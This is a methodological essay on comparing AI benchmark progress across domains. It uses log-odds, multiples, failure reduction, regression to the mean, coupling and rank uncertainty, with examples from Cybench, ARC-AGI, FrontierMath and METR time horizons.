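Reasoning is one such event, since it arrived in the middle of METR's series. If breakthroughs are frequent and roughly independent of each other, it is reasonable to expect the trend to continue. The trend gives much less reason for confidence if reasoning was a rare piece of luck. Curve-fitting can't show which is true, and Ge and colleagues leave the question to people who know the technology.

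The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the two-part model flattens and the exponential keeps climbing, so measurements from the spring of 2026 can't show whether a plateau is coming. But growth had already outpaced the exponential by February, so the two-part model's plateau is probably too low, if growth levels off at all.

### When the top score was 4%

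ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles that most people can solve. When the test appeared in March 2025, most AI models scored at or near zero, and the best scored about 4%. In an online debate that spring, one participant said a chart of the GPT models' results would be mostly a flat line, and saw no sign of rapid progress towards general intelligence.

Another pointed out that OpenAI's o1 scored 0.8% and its successor o3 scored 4% about a year later. That is a fivefold rise, or a little over two doublings, and exponential growth does look flat at the start. The first replied that someone who eats one sandwich today and two tomorrow has also doubled their consumption, and that what matters is whether the growth continues.

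Both participants had a point about the evidence. A few solved puzzles are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate, as the second participant admitted, but low scores are also weak evidence that growth will be slow.

The top score passed 80% in February 2026 and 90% by July. The flat-line reading was wrong about the test, and the two-doublings reading would have been far too low. At fivefold growth a year, a score of 4% in the spring of 2025 would have become about 15% by February, and a logistic curve with the same early growth gives about 14%.

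In log-odds, the score rose by about 1.6 in the year before the debate and by more than 4.5 in the roughly ten months after it. Knowing the ceiling didn't help here, because the growth rate changed. The best forecast in the debate came from a participant who looked at earlier tests instead of fitting a curve. He suggested that models might jump to very high scores within a generation or two, because they had done so on many of those tests.

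The later scores don't refute the sceptic's broader argument that ARC-AGI-2 measures a narrow skill and that even a perfect score would not show general intelligence. But he had said in advance that a high score within a few years would be a sign of incremental progress, so by his own standard the later scores show some progress.

### Does the test level off, or the ability?

Scores on a test can't exceed 100%, so anyone who predicts that they will level off is certain to be right eventually. But the underlying ability can keep growing after scores level off, so predicting that it will level off is a separate claim.

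Suppose the best system's score rises by a steady 3 log-odds a year on every test. It starts at 50% on one test, and a second test is 6 log-odds harder.

| Year | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 95% |

Between years 1 and 2, progress appears to slow to a stop on the easier test, while the score on the harder test increases tenfold. The same systems took both tests, and they improved at a constant rate throughout.

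If ability itself were slowing, scores would flatten well below the ceiling on several tests at once and stay there as new systems came out. That would not prove a permanent limit, because a new method might restart growth, as reasoning did on METR's tasks. But it would be evidence of a slowdown, whereas scores of 94% on GPQA Diamond and more than 90% on ARC-AGI-2 are too close to the ceiling to show whether ability is still growing.

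## Does a ranking of domains survive a change of measure?

Changing the measure of growth can reverse the ranking of some pairs of domains but not others. If one domain's success rate rose by a larger factor than another's, and its failure rate also fell by a larger factor, it ranks higher on percentage-point and log-odds gains too. If each domain leads on one of those two factors, the ranking depends on the measure. Both cases occur in recent AI results.

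### Six tests from the AI Index

*Technical Performance* (2026) is the chapter on what AI systems can do in the AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It reports that scores rose from 15% to 93% in cybersecurity, from under 10% to 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from about 60% to close to 100% in software engineering. Before ranking these rises, we need to know what the percentages mean and which dates they cover.

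The cybersecurity scores come from Cybench, which has 40 tasks from "capture the flag" contests, where entrants crack codes and exploit flaws in software. The first score dates from 2024 and the chart runs into 2026, so the rise may have taken well over a year. The exam score rose over one year, and Stanford HAI reports the gain as 30 points, which implies a starting score of about 8.3%.

The software figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a system must fix real problems reported in software projects. Stanford HAI expressed each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline, not as the share of tasks solved, so "close to 100%" means close to human performance. The best raw score on its list in February 2026 was 76.8%. The summary of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) also mentions the human baseline, but people can easily omit it when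 they quote the numbers.

Dividing both scores by the same human baseline leaves the multiple at about 1.7 but changes the failure reduction. On the scaled figures, nearly all of the gap to human performance disappeared. If the human baseline is about 77% of tasks solved, the unscaled score rose from about 46% to 77%, so failures fell from 54% to 23%, a reduction of 57%.

The table uses these raw estimates and adds three more tests from the chapter: OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer), Terminal-Bench (developers' jobs done by typing commands) and GPQA Diamond. The number in brackets is the test's rank.

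| Test | Rise | Multiple | Points gained | Failure reduction | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 15% to 93% | 6.2 (1) | 78 (1) | 92% (1) | 4.3 (1) |
| OSWorld | 12% to 66.3% | 5.5 (2) | 54 (3) | 62% (3) | 2.7 (2) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.3% to 38.3% | 4.6 (3) | 30 (5) | 33% (6) | 1.9 (4) |
| Terminal-Bench | 20% to 77.3% | 3.9 (4) | 57 (2) | 72% (2) | 2.6 (3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 46% to 77% | 1.7 (5) | 31 (4) | 57% (4) | 1.4 (5) |
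| GPQA Diamond | 87.7% to 93% | 1.1 (6) | 5 (6) | 43% (5) | 0.6 (6) |

Cybench ranks first on every measure. Humanity's Last Exam ranks above both software tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, when growth is measured as a multiple of the starting score, but it ranks last by percentage reduction in failures. Even GPQA Diamond ranks higher on that measure, because its failures fell by 43% although its score grew by only 6%.

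The six tests form 15 pairs, and in 11 of them the same test ranks higher on both the multiple and failure reduction. Three of the four reversals involve the exam, which had the lowest score at both the start and the end of the period.

The SWE-bench row is the least certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the previous edition of the AI Index for a one-year gain of 67.3 points on SWE-bench, so the score at the end of that year must have been at least 67.3%, well above 46%. The two editions may have used results from different agent software, which can change a model's score. If the rise was from 67% to 77%, it removed only about 30% of failures, and software ranks below the exam.

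Cybench ranks first only if we ignore how long its rise took. Stanford HAI says Cybench had the "steepest improvement rate" of any test in its section on AI agents, and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* repeats the phrase. If the rise took 18 months, the score grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year, which is less than OSWorld, the exam and Terminal-Bench. GAIA, a test of general assistants in the same section, went from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025. At that pace, Cybench's 78-point rise would have taken less than a year.

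### Log-odds near 100%

Log-odds become unstable when a score nears 100%, because the odds divide successes by failures, and few failures remain. On a test of 40 tasks like Cybench, going from 20 solved tasks to 21 adds 0.1 to the log-odds. Going from 37 to 38 adds 0.43, and from 38 to 39 adds 0.72. Solving the 40th makes the log-odds infinite, so a domain that rises from 99% to 100% would outrank one that rises from 1% to 99%.

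Cybench has already reached this point. On 35 of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 100%, according to *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's own results. The corresponding log-odds are 2.1, 3.2 and infinity.

Even rounding affects the log-odds. Opus 4.6 made 30 attempts at each of the 35 tasks, for a total of 1,050. Its score would round to 100% with either one failure or five, but the log-odds would be 7.0 with one and 5.3 with five. AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) instead describes the Opus 4.6 result as about 100% when a task counts as solved after one success in 30 tries. Under that more generous rule, the model could have failed many attempts and still scored about 100%.

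### Two tests that began near zero

The measures differ most on tests where scores started near zero. ARC-AGI-3, launched by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The best score at launch was 0.50%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

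Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 and, according to Stanford HAI, 31.3% by the end of that year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

| Measure | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Under 6 months | About 14 months | |
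| Multiple | 125 | 20 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| Points gained | 62 | 93 | FrontierMath |
| Failure reduction | 63% | 97% | FrontierMath |
| Log-odds gain | 5.8 | 6.6 | FrontierMath |
| Log-odds gain per year | More than 11 | 5.7 | ARC-AGI-3 |

ARC-AGI-3 has by far the larger multiple, but FrontierMath gained more in log-odds. Per year, ARC-AGI-3 gained about twice as much in log-odds as FrontierMath. Failures fell by a larger factor on FrontierMath and also fell faster, halving roughly every two and a half months, compared with every four months on ARC-AGI-3.

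The large multiple is also very sensitive to the baseline. ARC Prize's paper first gave the best launch score as 0.37%, then raised it to 0.50% in an April revision. Using the lower figure increases the multiple by about a third, from 125 to 169, but increases the log-odds gain only from 5.8 to 6.1.

FrontierMath's log-odds gain is sensitive to its final score, which is consistent with 42 of 43 problems solved. If 40 had been solved, the gain would have been 5.5, and ARC-AGI-3 would have had the larger total gain as well as the larger gain per year.

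The two FrontierMath scores also come from different versions of the test. The launch score is for the original 50 problems, and the final score is for the 43 problems in a set that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026. If one correct answer had been marked wrong at launch because of a faulty problem, the true baseline would have been about 7% and the multiple about 14.

Failure reduction and log-odds fit ARC-AGI-3 only loosely. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the score depends on how efficiently a system acts compared with people, not on a pass/fail result. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra failed 37.3% of the games. ARC Prize also reported, in a thread about an earlier record of 1.5% (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*), that it had reworded its standard prompt to encourage models to carry notes from one move to the next. Some of the later gain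 may come from the new wording.

The software around the model makes a much larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the score was 99.9%. News reports compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison.

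Using the same harness for both models gives a multiple of 8 and a log-odds gain of 3.0, while the mismatched comparison gives 13 and 9.4. The mismatch inflates log-odds much more than the multiple because 99.9% is so close to the ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was also partly due to its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled the score.

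### Why successes and failures can give opposite rankings

Let R be the factor by which a domain's successes grew, and S the factor by which its failures shrank. For Cybench, R is 93/15 = 6.2 and S is 85/7 = 12.1. Two of the other measures follow from these:

- growth in odds = R × S
- percentage-point gain, as a fraction = (R − 1)(S − 1) / (RS − 1)

When a score improves, R and S are both above 1, and both results increase with either one. A domain that leads on both R and S therefore leads on all four measures, as Cybench does.

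But suppose two domains have the same growth in odds from different baselines. R × S is then the same for both, so the domain with the larger R has the smaller S, and ranking them by successes always gives the opposite order to ranking them by failures. Reversals are therefore most likely when domains have similar growth in odds from very different baselines, which is when people most want a measure to separate them.

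James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer, has described the same problem in health statistics since 1987, according to *Emerging European recognition of the Scanlan's Rule in health disparities research* (Scanlan, 2010). He compares two groups of people instead of two dates. He argues that as an outcome becomes rarer, the ratio between the groups' rates of experiencing it tends to grow, while the ratio between their rates of avoiding it tends to shrink.

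Suppose, for example, that two groups take a test and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. With a higher pass mark, 20% of the stronger group and 37% of the weaker group fail. With a lower one, 5% and 13% fail.

| Comparison between groups | Higher pass mark | Lower pass mark | The gap seems to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.8 | 2.5 | widen |
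| Ratio of pass rates | 1.26 | 1.09 | narrow |
| Difference in points | 17 | 8 | narrow |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.7 | widen |

Nobody's ability has changed. Scanlan explains that as an outcome becomes rarer, it is concentrated among the people most susceptible to it, and the disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of them. The few people who fail the easier test come from the very bottom of the range, where the weaker group makes up the largest share.

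One of his examples is infant mortality in Minnesota, where commentators saw a contradiction between the state's low overall rate and its large relative difference between black and white infants. Scanlan replied in the Star Tribune that the large relative difference was unsurprising because Minnesota had the sixth-lowest white rate and the seventh-lowest black rate.

A ranking of domains by AI improvement can reverse when the measure changes. If answer quality follows a bell curve, a rise of one standard deviation in the average might take the pass rate from 2.3% to 16% in one domain and from 50% to 84% in another. Successes grow by a factor of 7 in the first domain and 1.7 in the second, while failures shrink by factors of 1.2 and 3.1. The first domain therefore ranks higher by growth in successes but lower by reduction in failures, even though the underlying improvement is identical.

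Log-odds don't make the gains equal here, since they are 2.1 and 1.7. They would be equal if the pass rates followed logistic curves, but the pass rates follow bell curves. Scanlan (2008), in *Approaches to measuring health disparities that are unaffected by the prevalence of an outcome*, makes the related point that odds ratios also change as an outcome becomes more or less common.

*Disparities in Socio-Economic Outcomes* (2012) treats Scanlan's rule as a rule of thumb that needs a proof. The paper states a condition for calling one group disadvantaged, based on stochastic ordering, which compares whole distributions instead of just averages, and proves that the rule holds whenever the condition is met. Real data may not meet this condition, so we can't assume that every widening ratio is just a result of an outcome becoming rarer.

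A ratio can also matter even when its rise was predictable. If infants in one group die at twice the rate of infants in another, the extra deaths are real whether or not the ratio was expected to rise. Scanlan's argument is strongest against using the ratio alone to judge whether conditions have become more or less equal. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (Keppel, Pamuk and colleagues, 2005) lists the choice between favourable and adverse events as one of six issues that affect measurements of disparity.

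### When to count successes and when to count failures

Counting successes is better when failed attempts matter little and a success is easy to recognise. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a tenfold rise from 2% to 20% cuts the average from 50 to 5. For a mathematician who can check proofs automatically, or an attacker who needs only one way into a network, a large multiple from a low baseline is a real change. The change matters less if the system fails at the same tasks every time, because more attempts won't help.

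Counting failures is more useful than counting successes when each failure does a lot of harm, or when nobody checks the work. If a system's success rate rises from 90% to 99%, its failures on 1,000 jobs fall from 100 to 10, while its successes grow by only 10%. The drop in failures could decide whether a company needs a person to check every job. Margondai and colleagues stress the gap between succeeding half the time and the reliability that economic work requires. A system whose success rate has grown tenfold, from 2% to 20%, is still far from that reliability.

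Percentage points are the natural measure when every completed job is worth the same and failures do little harm. An extra 30 points on 1,000 jobs means 300 more completed jobs, whether the score started at 2% or 50%.

Whether to count successes or failures can depend on who is using the system. An attacker who can keep trying benefits from the 6.2-fold rise in successes on Cybench. A company that relies on the system to find flaws before release has more reason to care about the share of tasks it fails, which fell from 85% to 7%.

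## How much of a steep rise comes from noise and from the choice of tests?

Noise can account for much of a large multiple when the baseline comes from only a few solved tasks. Even without noise, the choice of questions, dates and systems can make a rise look steeper than it was. Agreeing on a measure of growth doesn't remove either problem, although some measures are affected more than others.

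### One correct answer out of fifty

Suppose a system solves 1 of 50 tasks, and a year later its successor solves 10, a tenfold rise. The 50 tasks are only a sample of the tasks in the domain, and a different sample might have given 3 and 9, a threefold rise. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95 times in 100.

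Let c be the number of tasks solved at baseline, f the number solved at the end, and n the number of tasks in the test. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) in the logarithm of the multiple is approximately:

SE = √(1/c − 1/n + 1/f − 1/n)

The interval runs from the multiple divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to the multiple times e^(1.96 × SE). For the rise from 1 to 10, SE is √(1 − 0.02 + 0.1 − 0.02) = 1.03, so e^(1.96 × SE) is about 7.5. The interval runs from 10/7.5, or 1.3, to 10 × 7.5, or 75.

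| Tasks solved, out of 50 | Multiple | 95% interval | Points gained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 10 | 1.3 to 75 | 18 | 6 to 30 |
| 25 to 40 | 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.2 | 30 | 12 to 48 |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the first multiple comes from the term 1/c, which is 1 when the system solved a single task. A gain measured in percentage points doesn't have this weakness, and its interval is narrower for the domain that started low.

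The first multiple is about six times the second. By the same method, the interval for that ratio runs from 0.8 to 48, so the two domains could have grown by the same factor.

The formula is rough when counts are this small, and it treats the two scores as independent. If both systems attempted the same 50 tasks and the later one also solved the task the earlier one solved, the interval is only slightly narrower, at about 1.6 to 64.

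Cybench, which had the largest multiple of the six AI Index tests, has only 40 tasks, so its rise from 15% to 93% is from 6 solved tasks to 37. If each score came from one attempt at every task, the uncertainty interval around the multiple of 6.2 is about 2.9 to 13. The multiples for OSWorld, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench all fall within that interval, so Cybench's first place is less certain than it appeared in the table.

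The best remedy is to use a larger test and report the counts beside the multiple. Measuring the multiple to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction takes about 1,240 tasks for a rise from 2% to 20%, but only about 30 for a rise from 50% to 80%. Repeating the same tasks helps less, because it averages out luck in the attempts but not in the choice of tasks.

A baseline score of zero still gives some information. A system that solves 0 of 50 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate as high as about 6%. If its successor scores 20%, the true rate has probably risen at least threefold, though these scores can't set an upper limit on the increase.

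### Twenty identical domains

Luck at baseline does more damage when someone compares many domains and picks out the steepest. Take 20 domains, each with a 100-task test and a true baseline of 4%, and suppose that all of them rise to exactly 40%. Every true multiple is 10. The chance that a system with a 4% success rate solves no more than one of 100 tasks is:

0.96¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹⁹ = 0.087

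On average, then, one or two of the 20 domains will start with a score of 1% or less. At 1% the multiple is 40, and at 0% it is undefined. About two others will start at 7% or more and have a multiple below 6. A ranking by multiple would put the domain with the unluckiest starting score first, and a chart of all 20 would make weak domains appear to grow faster than strong ones.

This is *regression to the mean*. Extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones because they are partly due to luck. An analyst can correct for this by measuring the baseline twice, on different tasks, and using the first set of scores to decide which domains started low and the second to calculate their growth. A domain that scored 1% by bad luck would score 4% on average the second time, and its multiple would usually be near 10.

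This matters less when the true baselines are far apart. The six AI Index tests started between about 8% and 88%, and luck can explain only a small part of that spread. The problem is much bigger when people compare domains that all started in the low single digits.

### Why change depends on the baseline even when nothing links them

Low starters also seem to improve more because change is the final score minus the baseline. When someone compares change with baseline, the baseline is therefore part of both quantities. Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling*, and Oldham described its effect on such comparisons in 1962.

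Let x be the baseline and y the final score. Suppose that they have nothing to do with each other and have the same variance, V. The covariance of x with y − x is then −V, and the variance of y − x is 2V. The correlation between baseline and change is:

−V / √(V × 2V) = −1/√2 = −0.71

That is a strong correlation on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, even though the numbers are unrelated. If x and y have a correlation of r, which is usually positive, the formula becomes −√((1 − r)/2). It gives −0.5 when r is 0.5 and −0.22 when r is 0.9.

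MRC CBU's *An unbiased method of assessing the influence of baseline on change*, a note from a Cambridge brain-research unit, illustrates this with ten pairs of random numbers. The correlation between the first number and the drop from first to second was 0.60. (The sign is positive because the note subtracts the later score from the earlier one.)

Multiples have the same problem. In 1897, the statistician Karl Pearson warned of "spurious correlation" between ratios that share a denominator. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) uses Pearson's work to calculate the correlation to expect when percentage change doesn't really depend on the baseline. If the two measurements are unrelated and equally variable, the expected correlation is again 0.71 for a percentage reduction.

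In one of Tu's examples, surgeons treated 47 gum lesions to make the pockets around the teeth shallower. Deeper pockets shrank by a smaller percentage, although the correlation at first suggested the opposite. The correlation between a pocket's initial depth and its percentage reduction was 0.35, significantly above zero. But in these data, a correlation of 0.63 would be expected even if every pocket tended to shrink by the same percentage, and 0.35 is significantly lower than that.

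The relationship in the second example kept its direction. Among 100 people on treatment for HIV, those with the lowest counts of CD4 immune cells had the largest percentage increases, and the relationship was stronger than coupling would produce. Tu attributes this to patients gaining about the same number of cells whatever their starting count. The finding was real, but it came from dividing similar gains by different baselines.

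The psychiatrist Joseph Wilder had turned a similar pattern into a "law of initial value", which holds that the higher a bodily function starts, the less it responds to something that raises it. Researchers still find this pattern, for example in *Individual differences in brain attention networks* (2025), where people who started with poor executive control appeared to improve and those who started out good at two other attention skills appeared to get worse. The correlations between starting score and change were about −0.5, which coupling would produce if the first and second scores had equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. According to the paper, the law may reflect only statistical effects such as regression to the mean.

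### Do poor countries catch up?

Economists have made this mistake too. Friedman (1992), in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, traced one case to Horace Secrist, whose book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* argued that firms were becoming more alike. Secrist had grouped firms by their results in the first year and shown that the groups' averages drew closer together. In a 1933 review, the statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out that the averages would have moved apart if Secrist had grouped the same firms by their results in the last year.

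Nearly sixty years later, Friedman found the fallacy in a debate over whether poorer countries catch up with richer ones. A chart of 16 industrialized countries showed that those with the lowest productivity in 1950 grew fastest between then and 1979, and a reviewer had said it confirmed the catch-up theory. Friedman plotted the same growth rates against productivity in 1979 instead. Japan and the United States still fitted the theory, but the other 14 countries showed no significant relationship.

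This is often called Galton's fallacy, after Francis Galton's study of height. The sons of tall fathers tended to be shorter than their fathers, and the fathers of tall sons tended to be shorter than their sons. If regression to the mean proved convergence, heights would have to be both converging and diverging over time.

Suppose one country has an income of 10 and another has 40, and they swap places. The poor country's income has quadrupled and the rich country's has fallen by three-quarters, so growth is strongly related to a low start, but the gap between them has not changed. *Galton's fallacy and tests of the convergence hypothesis* (Quah, 1993) showed more generally that a regression of growth on initial income can have a slope of either sign while the distribution of incomes stays the same. Quah's more direct tests pointed towards divergence.

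Friedman, by contrast, thought that his 16 countries really had converged. His complaint was about the evidence.

### Telling real catch-up from the artefact

Hotelling's "real test" was whether the spread among individual firms shrank. Friedman accepted a version of it for countries, because the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) had fallen. Tu recommends the same statistic for percentage change. If every domain triples its score, the mean and the standard deviation both triple, so the coefficient stays the same. The coefficient usually falls if domains that start low grow by larger multiples.

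Another version, based on Oldham's work, compares change with the average of the first and last scores instead of with the baseline, which is equivalent to comparing the variances at the two dates. In the MRC CBU example, the correlation dropped from 0.60 to 0.16. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (2022) instead reports the ratio of the variances directly, on the grounds that a ratio other than 1 suggests a link that neither coupling nor regression to the mean produced.

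All these checks work only if measurement error is roughly equal at both dates, as the economist Moses Abramovitz pointed out to Friedman. Better statistics alone can make countries look more alike, because measurement error then adds less to the spread between them.

For AI scores near zero, this condition usually fails. In the 20 identical domains, the standard error of the logarithm of the score is about 0.49 at 4% and 0.12 at 40%. The spread of log scores would therefore shrink to about a quarter, which would look like rapid catch-up even though the domains never differed. Analysts can avoid this mistake by calculating the variance that sampling error should produce at each date, subtracting it from the observed variance, and comparing the remainders.

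Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) used simulated data to test several methods for estimating how a variable's baseline value relates to its later change. They simulated 500 children whose body mass index rose from age 5 to age 10, with a true correlation of 0.6 between baseline and change. The simple correlation between the two was always too low. Oldham's method was usually off too, because it measures the link between change and the midpoint rather than the baseline. The spread in body mass index could also increase without any link to the baseline if it rose at very different rates in different children.

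A method by Blomqvist gave the right answer on average. Let b be the slope when change is regressed on the baseline, and k the share of the variance in baseline scores that comes from measurement error. Then:

corrected slope = (b + k) / (1 − k)

If b is −0.3 and k is 0.2, the corrected slope is −0.125, so more than half of the apparent catch-up was an artefact. The method requires a good estimate of k. For test scores, the number of tasks gives a reasonable first estimate.

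A simpler check, when there are three or more dates, is to compare the rates of change in successive intervals. *Designing National Forest Inventories for Accurate Estimation of Soil Carbon Change* (2026) did this for 51 forest plots where researchers had measured the soil three times. A strong positive correlation between the first and second rates would suggest real change, because an unusually low first reading can exaggerate the rise only in the first interval. Chiolero and colleagues also favour repeated measurements, analysed with a model that fits a separate growth line to each individual.

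### Tests made from questions that models fail

Some benchmarks start low because their makers removed the questions that existing models could answer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, describes benchmarks as "often adversarially selected" in this way. It gives HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

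Suppose test-makers write 1,000 questions and the best model answers 800 correctly. They discard those 800 and publish the other 200 as a benchmark, on which the model scores 0%. A year later, a new model correctly answers 900 of the original questions, including 100 of the 200 in the benchmark, so it scores 50%. The best score has risen from 0% to 50% on the benchmark, but from 80% to 90% on all 1,000 questions.

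Both reports are correct, and the benchmark score equals the failure reduction on the full set. But a rise on a filtered test in one domain isn't comparable with a rise on an unfiltered test in another. The low start reflects how the makers chose the questions much more than how weak AI is in that domain.

Filtering also adds some regression to the mean. Suppose instead that the old model can never answer 500 of the 1,000 questions and gets each of the others right half the time. On the first try it will fail about 750 questions, which become the test. If the same model tries again, it will get about 125 of those 750 right and score 17%, without having improved.

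The best remedy is to write the questions without looking at how current models perform. METR's researchers wrote the 66 shortest tasks in their collection before they saw any AI attempts, and they chose most of the longer software tasks for realism instead of maximum difficulty. If a benchmark's makers have already filtered its questions by how models performed, they can also publish results on the discarded questions and rerun the old models to get a fair baseline.

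### Start dates, time windows and records

Choosing a start date after seeing the curve can make growth look much faster. Suppose a frontier score is 2% in January, April and July, then 20% in October. A chart that starts in January shows a tenfold rise in nine months, and one that starts in July shows the same rise in three.

Converting each multiple to a yearly one, as with Cybench's possible 18-month rise, adjusts for windows of different lengths. The conversion raises the multiple to the power of 12 divided by the number of months, which can also magnify errors. If the rise from 1 to 10 solved tasks took only six months, the yearly multiple is 100, with an interval from about 1.8 to 5,700. Using the same calendar window for every domain is safer when the dates allow it.

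It also helps to fix the start date in advance, for instance at the test's release, and then check whether other dates change the answer. Kwa and colleagues checked this for time horizons. Without the shortest tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025, so their main estimate didn't depend much on the early models. They still thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

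Frontier scores are biased upward because they keep the best result from many systems. If ten systems each have a true success rate of 4% on a 100-task test and their luck is independent, the best of them will score about 7% on average. A domain where researchers tested one system at the start and ten at the end could therefore show a 1.8-fold rise with no real improvement. The bias is smaller if the systems tend to solve the same tasks. Because a frontier score can't fall, a lucky record stays on the chart until another system beats it.

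Retesting the record holder removes most of this bias, as long as the new score replaces the old one even when it is lower. Comparing similar numbers of systems at each date also helps.

### How certain is a rank?

A ranking of domains usually gives each one a single place, even when the differences between domains are smaller than the errors in the estimates. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to put a confidence interval on each rank.

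They explain it with five American areas, ranked by how far children rise in income compared with their parents. Trenton came third. The method calculates the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with intervals wide enough that all four are likely to contain the true differences. Linton was clearly ahead of Trenton, so Trenton could rank no higher than second. Albany was clearly behind, so Trenton could rank no lower than fourth. The intervals for the other two areas didn't show whether Trenton was ahead or behind, so its rank could be anywhere from second to fourth.

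The ranges can be wide even with large samples. In *csranks*, Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the 2018 mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom ranked 13th of 37 countries, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could have belonged in the top five. The bottom of the table was much clearer, with Colombia last at the 95% level.

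The same method can rank domains by growth, using the logarithm of each domain's growth multiple and the standard error from the formula for small counts. The domain that rose from 1 to 10 solved tasks and the one that rose from 25 to 40 would then each rank "first or second", even though their multiples are 10 and 1.6.

Ranks are less certain when groups are smaller and more numerous. Mogstad and colleagues found that ranking the 50 most populous areas was informative, but ranking every area or individual neighbourhoods was much less so. Likewise, a ranking of broad AI domains with hundreds of tasks each is more trustworthy than a ranking of dozens of narrow skills with ten or twenty tasks each.

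## Does human working time put every domain on the same scale?

Human working time gives every domain the same unit, but an hour of work in one domain can be much harder for AI than an hour in another. It is therefore better for comparing how fast AI is improving in each domain than for comparing how capable it is. If the people whose work was timed in one domain all worked at half speed, AI would appear able to complete tasks twice as long there, but that length would double just as often. Even measured growth rates depend on how well a task's length predicts whether AI will succeed at it, and researchers have sometimes had to assume how strong that relationship is.

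### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure a time horizon and follow it over time:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is 2 hours if one person took 1 hour and another took 4.
2. An AI system attempts the same tasks, six times each.
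3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR repeats this for successive models and fits an exponential trend to their horizons by release date, which gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the system's time horizon and β the slope. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. The average slope on METR's own tasks is about 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* With that slope, a system with a one-hour horizon would perform like this:

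| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The slope also determines the horizon at other success rates. If the slope is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a wider gap that implies a slope of about 0.4.

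A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For any two models, the doubling time is the number of months between them divided by log₂(h₂/h₁), where h₁ and h₂ are the earlier and later models' time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is a 45-fold rise, or 5.5 doublings in 29 months, so the horizon doubled about every 5.3 months.

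### A unit with no floor or ceiling

When a system's horizon doubles, log₂(h/t) rises by 1 for every task, so the log-odds of success rise by β, whether the system had been solving 1% of such tasks or 90%. A doubling time is therefore a growth rate in log-odds, expressed in terms of task length. With a slope β of 0.6 and a doubling time of four months, log-odds rise by 1.8 a year.

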